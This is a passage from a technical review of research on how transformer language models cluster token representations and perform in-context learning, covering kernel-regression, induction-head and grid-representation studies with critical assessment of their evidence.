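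Isobe and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 64 tokens on a circle. The tokens started close together, and one of the losses rewarded them for pointing at a right angle to their starting direction. After training, they stayed near that direction for most of the depth and turned only near the end. All 20 runs at the standard settings showed the three phases. Strong noise weakened the clustering, and tokens that started spread around the circle went through the three phases only if they gathered early.

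The researchers say that these simulations are not measurements on pretrained models. They mention two possible parallels in real language models, which can lose many middle layers with little damage and whose hidden states sometimes change sharply near the output.

The available measurements do not clearly support the predicted escape. In the forum comparison, the tokens in the trained GPT-2 Large moved apart through the middle layers and came closer together only at the end, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The entropy curves of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues look more like the three phases, since entropy falls early, stays low and recovers in the last layers. But their intervention on the first token shows that most of the drop in entropy does not reflect clustering.

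The theory also leaves out any effect of training on attention itself. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* proves that suitable query and key matrices can keep tokens in separate directions permanently. With such matrices, no late escape is necessary.

### Useful structure or a tendency to resist

Rigollet calls arrangements with several clusters desirable, while the forum experimenters say training works against clustering. Experiments that change the attention mechanism test these views more directly, because they show whether predictions improve when tokens become more or less alike.

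Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained GPT-2 Medium from scratch on Wikipedia text and found that the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1, both in the twelfth layer and in the last. They then trained a version in which each layer combines its attention scores with those of earlier layers. Tokens became less similar, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 20.85 to 19.61.

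This supports the view that too much similarity is harmful, but the new version also changed the residual connection, so the improvement may have another cause. A model may also be able to tell two tokens apart even when their cosine is high. For example, if two tokens of length 1 are at a right angle, adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to each, to both of them raises their cosine from 0 to 0.9. The difference between the tokens is unchanged, and a later layer can still use it.

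Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, changed attention heads to make it easier for tokens to cluster. An ordinary head adds a weighted average of the tokens to each token. A Laplacian head subtracts that average from the token, multiplies the difference by learned matrices, and adds the result to the token. If the matrices only scale the difference by a number between −1 and 0, the token moves part of the way to the average, which is a mean-shift step.

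In a language model with 1.45 billion parameters, replacing all heads with Laplacian heads lowered the prediction error by 0.9%, from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. Masumura and Taki's change gave a reduction of about 2%, with perplexity converted to the same kind of measure.

With the Laplacian heads, the tokens of a text varied in fewer directions, but tokens followed by different words became easier to separate. The two experiments are therefore compatible. A language model benefits if tokens followed by the same word have similar hidden states, but it would predict the same word at every position if all hidden states became alike.

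Image classification has no such conflict, because all parts of an image share one label. In an ordinary vision transformer, the cosine similarities between tokens stayed low at every layer. Laplacian heads raised them, and accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark increased from 81.5% to as much as 82.7%.

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) reports a similar effect for text encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector. Fine-tuning a language model for this purpose tends to make the tokens within a text more alike, especially in the later layers. Training can therefore increase or reduce clustering, depending on which differences between tokens the task requires.

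Pham and colleagues provide some further evidence that tokens can form groups in a model that predicts well. They trained a 24-layer language model under constraints that made tokens either shrink towards the origin or grow. Shrinking harmed performance. When tokens grew, those of the complete model followed a few similar paths in the later layers. The harm from shrinking is not direct evidence against clusters on the sphere, because shrinking towards the origin differs from gathering in one direction.

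Viswanathan and colleagues also found that prompts whose next words were easier to predict had a lower intrinsic dimension, which suggests that concentration can accompany successful prediction. The finding is only a correlation, and the cause may be that predictable text is more repetitive.

There is good evidence that trained language models avoid complete collapse at their normal depth, and fairly good evidence that some grouping by next word helps them. The evidence that the particular clusters HDBSCAN found help them is much weaker, because the experimenters did not move tokens between clusters to see whether the predictions changed. The prompts were also ordinary passages of prose, code and mathematics, without labelled demonstrations, so the experiments could not test whether such clusters follow the labels in a prompt.

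## Measurements of in-context learning in pretrained language models

Researchers can check whether a pretrained model compares the test input with the labelled demonstrations in its prompt, as kernel regression does. They can also check whether the model's hidden states group by label, and whether the demonstrations cause this grouping.

### Votes reconstructed from GPT-J's attention

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that language models take a similarity-weighted vote over the labels in the prompt. They started from an ideal predictor, not a transformer. In their theory, training text comes from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token from each. Every task is one such process, and a Bayesian predictor infers from the prompt which one is at work. As the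 number of demonstrations n grows, its probabilities approach those of kernel regression with the kernel

$$K(x, x') = \text{vec}(T_x)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \text{vec}(T_{x'})$$

The matrix $T_x$ describes how the unobserved state can change while the process emits the input $x$. The operator vec flattens this matrix into a vector, and Σ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. Two inputs therefore count as similar if they lead to similar expectations about what follows.

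The guarantee is weak for short prompts. One term in the error bound is $\sqrt{\ln(4m/\delta)/2n}$ for $n$ demonstrations, $m$ possible tokens and a confidence of 1 − δ. With 50,000 tokens and 95% confidence, this term is 0.97 for 8 demonstrations, which allows almost any prediction, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 760. Another term doesn't shrink as demonstrations are added, because it depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text as a whole. Han and colleagues also argue that the vote is more practical than computing the Bayesian answer directly, which takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with every demonstration, because one attention layer can take a vote over any number of them.

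They tested the idea on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads, using SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. For each head, they took the highest attention weight that the final token gave to any token in each demonstration. They averaged the demonstrations' labels using these weights and compared the result with the model's answer. For the best head, in layer 17, the result matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct label 86.4% of the time. On five other datasets, the result from the best head for each dataset matched the model's answer 63% to 84% of the time.

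These figures are the maximum over 448 heads, so they overstate how well a typical head, or one chosen in advance, would do. When Han and colleagues used the same head for every dataset, agreement on those five fell to between 62% and 74%. Some of the numbers also conflict. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the selected head's vote was correct 97.4% of the time and GPT-J was correct 38.3% of the time. With those accuracies, the two could agree on at most 41% of the inputs, but the reported agreement is 63%.

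A head can also match the answer without contributing to it. Suppose GPT-J classifies a review as positive from its words alone, and a head then attends to the demonstrations labelled "positive". A vote weighted by that head's attention would give the right answer even though the model had already computed it.

The experiment is more informative about which similarity measure a vote would need. General resemblance between texts is not enough, since kernel regression with two standard sentence encoders, which give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, was correct on only 50% and 52% of the SST-2 sentences. When it used the attention of the best head as the similarity measure, it reached 79%, close to GPT-J's own 80.5% in the same comparison. The heads whose votes best matched the model tended to attend to demonstrations for which GPT-J, given the text alone, predicted similar next words,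 although the correlation was modest.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* makes the vote explicit in tabular models, which are transformers pretrained to fill in one column of a table from labelled rows in the prompt. It replaces the last part of such a model with kernel regression or a K-nearest-neighbour vote, then trains the model further. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing tabular models, so using a final vote loses little accuracy once the rows have suitable vectors. But the designers imposed this vote, and the earlier layers, which have access to the labels, may already have moved each test row close to rows with the predicted label.

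### Order effects, random labels and fixed shifts

Han and colleagues concede that their kernel regression account leaves two observations unexplained. Reordering the demonstrations can change a language model's answer, but kernel regression gives the same prediction in any order. Models also often remain fairly accurate when the demonstrations have random labels, whereas kernel regression on random labels is no better than chance. They suggest that models combine kernel regression with what they learned in pretraining.

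*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account, based on Llama 3 and Falcon models. In the early layers, the content of each text collects in the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". The label token then copies this content. Later, the colon after the test input attends to the label tokens and copies from them, giving more weight to those whose texts resemble the test input.

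This account suggests reasons for both observations. Hidden states at nearby positions resemble each other even when the texts differ, so the last demonstrations get extra weight. A kernel that compares positions as well as texts would also favour later demonstrations. Cho and colleagues count such order effects against kernel regression, but their objection applies only to kernels that compare texts alone. As for wrong labels, a label token contains both the meaning of the label and the content of the text, so a favourable review labelled "negative" still leaves some trace of praise in that token.

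Cho and colleagues then removed individual attention connections from Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, the intact model was 68.6% accurate.

| Removed in all layers | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| From the words of the test input to the colon after it | −28.4 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the colon after the test input | −10.2 |
| For comparison: no demonstrations at all | −17.9 |

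Removing the same number of unrelated connections changed accuracy by less than one point, so the direct path from the labels to the test input accounts for more than half of the benefit of demonstrations. But the search for similar texts relies on the label tokens containing the content of those texts, and cutting the connection that is supposed to supply it lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. The label tokens may still get this content by attending directly to the words of the review. If they do not, most of what the labels contribute depends little on which demonstration is most similar to the test input.

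The attention patterns support the same conclusion. Cho and colleagues call an attention head an induction head if it gives the label tokens much more attention than an even spread would. More than half of these heads copied labels roughly in proportion to how often each occurred in the prompt, without favouring labels that matched the correct answer.

A result from Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, is harder to reconcile with a similarity vote. They measured how demonstrations change Llama 3 8B's hidden state after an SST-2 sentence and averaged this change over many sentences. They then scored each possible answer word $w$ for a new sentence by

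$$\langle E_w, h\rangle + \lambda\,\langle E_w, \bar c\rangle$$

where $E_w$ is the vector that the output layer uses for the word, $h$ is the sentence's hidden state without any demonstrations, $\bar c$ is the average change, and λ sets its strength. With the best layers and λ, this reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model with demonstrations.

The average change is the same for every sentence, so the second term adds a fixed amount to each word's score. It can raise "positive" and "negative" above other words and adjust the balance between them. It can't depend on which demonstrations resemble the sentence, so most of the accuracy on this task can be reached without comparing examples. The method scored much lower on tasks with four and six categories, but so did the model with demonstrations. Choraria and colleagues describe their scheme as retrieval from memory,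 but the memories are the words in the vocabulary, not the demonstrations.

### Separable labels and aligned labels

If a fixed shift is enough, favourable and unfavourable reviews must already have different hidden states before the model sees any demonstration. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, using seven Llama and Gemma models and six classification datasets, normally with eight demonstrations per prompt. They recorded the hidden state of the last token of each test input, from which the model predicts the label, and measured two properties in every layer.

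Separability is the largest share of hidden states that a linear boundary can classify correctly. Yang and colleagues estimated it by training a logistic classifier on some of the hidden states and testing it on the rest. Alignment is how much the hidden states differ along the direction that the output layer uses to choose between the label words, which is $E_A - E_B$ for labels A and B. The hidden states must also favour the label words over the rest of the vocabulary.

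For example, suppose the model outputs "positive" when the first coordinate of the hidden state is above zero and "negative" otherwise. If favourable reviews lie at (2, 1) and unfavourable ones at (2, −1), a boundary can separate them perfectly, but the model outputs "positive" for both. If the two groups lie at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), they are just as far apart, and the model classifies every review correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy cannot exceed separability, and that perfect alignment is needed to guarantee that accuracy reaches this limit.

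In Llama 2 70B, the hidden states were almost as separable without demonstrations as with them, even though demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points. Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in the later layers, but only when the prompt contained demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 improved alignment but hardly changed separability.

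A gain of 80 points implies that accuracy was near zero without demonstrations. Guessing among the permitted labels would be right at least one time in six on each of these datasets, so the model must mostly have produced words that weren't labels. Much of the gain therefore came from learning the answer format.

The alignment results are also consistent with a similarity vote. Accuracy and alignment both improved when the demonstrations were the nearest neighbours of each test input. A vote could produce this result, because copying the labels of similar demonstrations would move a hidden state towards the correct label word. But a fixed shift could raise alignment too, and the layer-by-layer measurements do not distinguish between the two.

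Cho and colleagues found a similar gap between the information in hidden states and the model's answers. They computed an average hidden state for each label from 256 examples and gave each test input the label of the nearest average. With Llama 3 70B, this method was 83.2% accurate, compared with 66.2% for the model's own answers. It was already 84.3% accurate when applied after 34 of the 80 layers. The comparison favours the averages, which use 256 labelled examples while the prompt has four, but it confirms that information about the labels is present early.

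These results support label clustering only in a loose sense. A flat boundary or a nearest-average rule can split a single even cloud of points into two halves, so high scores don't show that the labels form compact groups with gaps between them.

### Which heads separate and which align

Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise in separability to previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one. They attribute the later rise in alignment to induction heads. At the final colon of a prompt, a previous-token head attends to the word "Answer" before it, and an induction head attends to the labels that followed earlier colons.

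The researchers ranked all heads by how strongly they showed each pattern and switched off the top 10% of each type. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 33.1% without the previous-token heads and to 2.5% without the induction heads. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79.1%. Removing the previous-token heads mainly reduced separability, while removing the induction heads eliminated most of the alignment but left separability largely intact.

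An accuracy of 2.5% is again far below guessing, so the model had mostly stopped naming labels. The experiment shows that induction heads supply the label words, but not that the heads choose among them by finding similar demonstrations. Scoring only the permitted labels after switching off the heads would show how much of the ability to choose remains. Yang and colleagues also added the output of induction heads to the hidden states of prompts without demonstrations, and accuracy rose substantially. This confirms that the output helps to produce an answer, but it also doesn't show whether the heads choose labels by finding similar demonstrations.

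Choraria and colleagues repeated the measurements of separability and alignment on Llama 3 8B with three datasets. A logistic classifier worked best on the early to middle layers, and the similarity between the hidden states and the correct label's output vector rose only in the final layers. The original study already included this model and two of the datasets, so the main extension is the third dataset, which covers news topics.

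Sentiment, news topics and types of question appear in ordinary text, so pretraining may explain why the hidden states are separable without demonstrations. When a prompt introduces relationships that are absent from the pretraining text, any grouping has to come from the prompt.

### Words that arrange themselves like a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk that always moved to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the list. Accuracy was the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours of the current word.

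They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages along their two main directions of variation. After 1,400 tokens, the plot resembled the grid. When they arranged the words on a ring instead, the plot became a ring. When they put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two directions still showed the usual weekly order, and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth.

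To measure how well hidden states matched a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would be zero if all words collapsed to one point, but the plots show that they stayed distinct. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict.

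They also considered whether the model might just be copying. With $n$ words, a model that copies correctly whenever the current word has appeared before would succeed with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^l$ after $l$ tokens. For 50 words, this is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy didn't fit this curve, or the one for copying that requires two earlier appearances, because it rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, but not copying that gradually becomes reliable.

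### The reply that copying is enough

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model doesn't need a map of the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, an induction head can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This prediction is always valid because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours.

In Arditi's reproduction, the intact model, which has 1,024 attention heads, reached an accuracy of about 0.90. Switching off the four strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and switching off the 32 strongest lowered it to about 0.40. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads, which the induction heads depend on, lowered it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

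The grid pattern remained without the induction heads, even though accuracy had fallen by more than half, so a grid-like arrangement is not enough for good predictions. The pattern disappeared when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads, which suggests that these heads produce it. They add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's hidden state therefore contains a mixture of information about its neighbours.

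Arditi showed that one round of such mixing turns random vectors into a grid:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The effect is easiest to calculate for words on a ring, where each has two neighbours. Suppose that the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so all their cosine similarities are 0. After mixing, the squared length of each vector is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The dot product of two neighbours is ½ + ½ = 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.67. Words two steps apart share one neighbour, which gives 0.17, and more distant words remain at 0. Similarity now falls with distance around the ring, and a plot of the main directions of variation displays the ring.

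Like a mean-shift step, the mixing moves each vector towards an average of others. But it averages the vectors of words that occur next to each other, whereas mean shift averages vectors that are already similar.

Arditi acknowledges that the account is incomplete. The toy model leaves out the transformation that real heads apply to a vector before adding it. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the prompt, so the grid should appear early, but it becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging over more occurrences can't explain the delay in Park and colleagues' plots, because they always used the last 50 tokens, or about three occurrences of each word.

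### Does the grid pattern have a function?

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) edited the hidden states to remove three directions that contained most of the grid pattern. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Ransome concludes that the pattern is part of how the model makes its predictions. The test is not decisive, because the same directions probably also carry information about the current and preceding words, which induction heads need. Removing them would then lower accuracy even if the grid pattern had no function.

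Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They mixed segments of two random walks over the same 16 words, one on a grid and one on a ring. When the two walks had equal shares, both shapes were visible in the hidden states, in orthogonal directions. They argue that copying would produce a single blend. But the main directions of variation are orthogonal by construction, and a blend of two patterns may still contain both. Applying Arditi's mixing formula to the combined walks would show whether it does. Their energy measure is also inconclusive. A lower value indicates a better match, but the measure rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the context of a ring walk grew.

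They also took the hidden state of the last word in a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the ring prompt. However, those pairs had occurred many times in the grid prompt, so an induction head could have put the prediction in the inserted state. In the last layer, transfer is unavoidable because the prediction depends only on the state they replaced.

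In a second, more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states in grid and ring prompts and added a multiple of it to the hidden states in new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. One direction can thus influence predictions for many different words. Part of the effect may simply be a fixed bonus for the four central words. A random walk on the grid visits these words twice as often as the corners, so such a bonus would on average favour grid neighbours over ring neighbours.

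The evidence better supports copying by induction heads as the explanation for the accuracy, because switching off these heads lowers accuracy far more than switching off random ones. It is not yet known whether the grid pattern also contributes.

### Is an induction head a nearest-neighbour lookup?

Induction heads appear during training at the same time as a sharp drop in prediction error. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers widely cite this as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general. If induction heads are nearest-neighbour lookups, the same evidence might seem to support the neighbour account.

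In an idealised form, an induction head at token $i$ computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i} w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,\, x_{j-1}\rangle}}{\sum_{k=2}^{i} e^{\beta\langle x_i,\, x_{k-1}\rangle}}$$

An induction head performs kernel regression in which every token of the prompt is an input and the token after it is the label. Suppose the current token is "apple", which occurred four times before, followed by "bird" three times and by "house" once. With a large β, the head gives "bird" 75% and "house" 25%, which is a vote among the four nearest neighbours, all at distance zero. An induction head is therefore a nearest-neighbour lookup by definition. This description adds nothing in the grid task, because the matches are exact and the degree of similarity has no role.

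Exact matching isn't enough to classify the film reviews. In the prompt with three demonstrations, the same colon precedes every label, so a head that compares only the tokens themselves gives each label the same weight. It would give "negative" a probability of 67% for any review, including "Warm, clever and very funny". To do better, it has to compare the information about the reviews in the colons' hidden states. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related limitation. When two tokens have followed the same word earlier, a basic induction head cannot select the right one, but "adaptive" induction heads learn to attend to the one from the right context.

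The neighbour account adds something new only where similarity comes in degrees. To test it, a researcher must first define similarity without using the attention weights of the prompts under study. Otherwise, any demonstration that gets attention counts as near, and no result could contradict the account. The similarity measure should then predict the effect of changing a label. Suppose it gives four demonstrations weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Changing the nearest label from "positive" to "negative" should lower the vote for "positive" by 60 percentage points, and making the same change to a demonstration weighted 0.1 should lower it by 10. If the head instead copies labels in proportion to their frequency, either change should lower it by 25.

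The predictions should also hold when a demonstration's text changes but its label stays the same. Rewriting a distant review to closely resemble the test input should increase its label's influence. If the increase matches the measure's predictions on new prompts, then "nearest-neighbour lookup" explains which demonstrations matter and by how much, which the term "induction head" does not.
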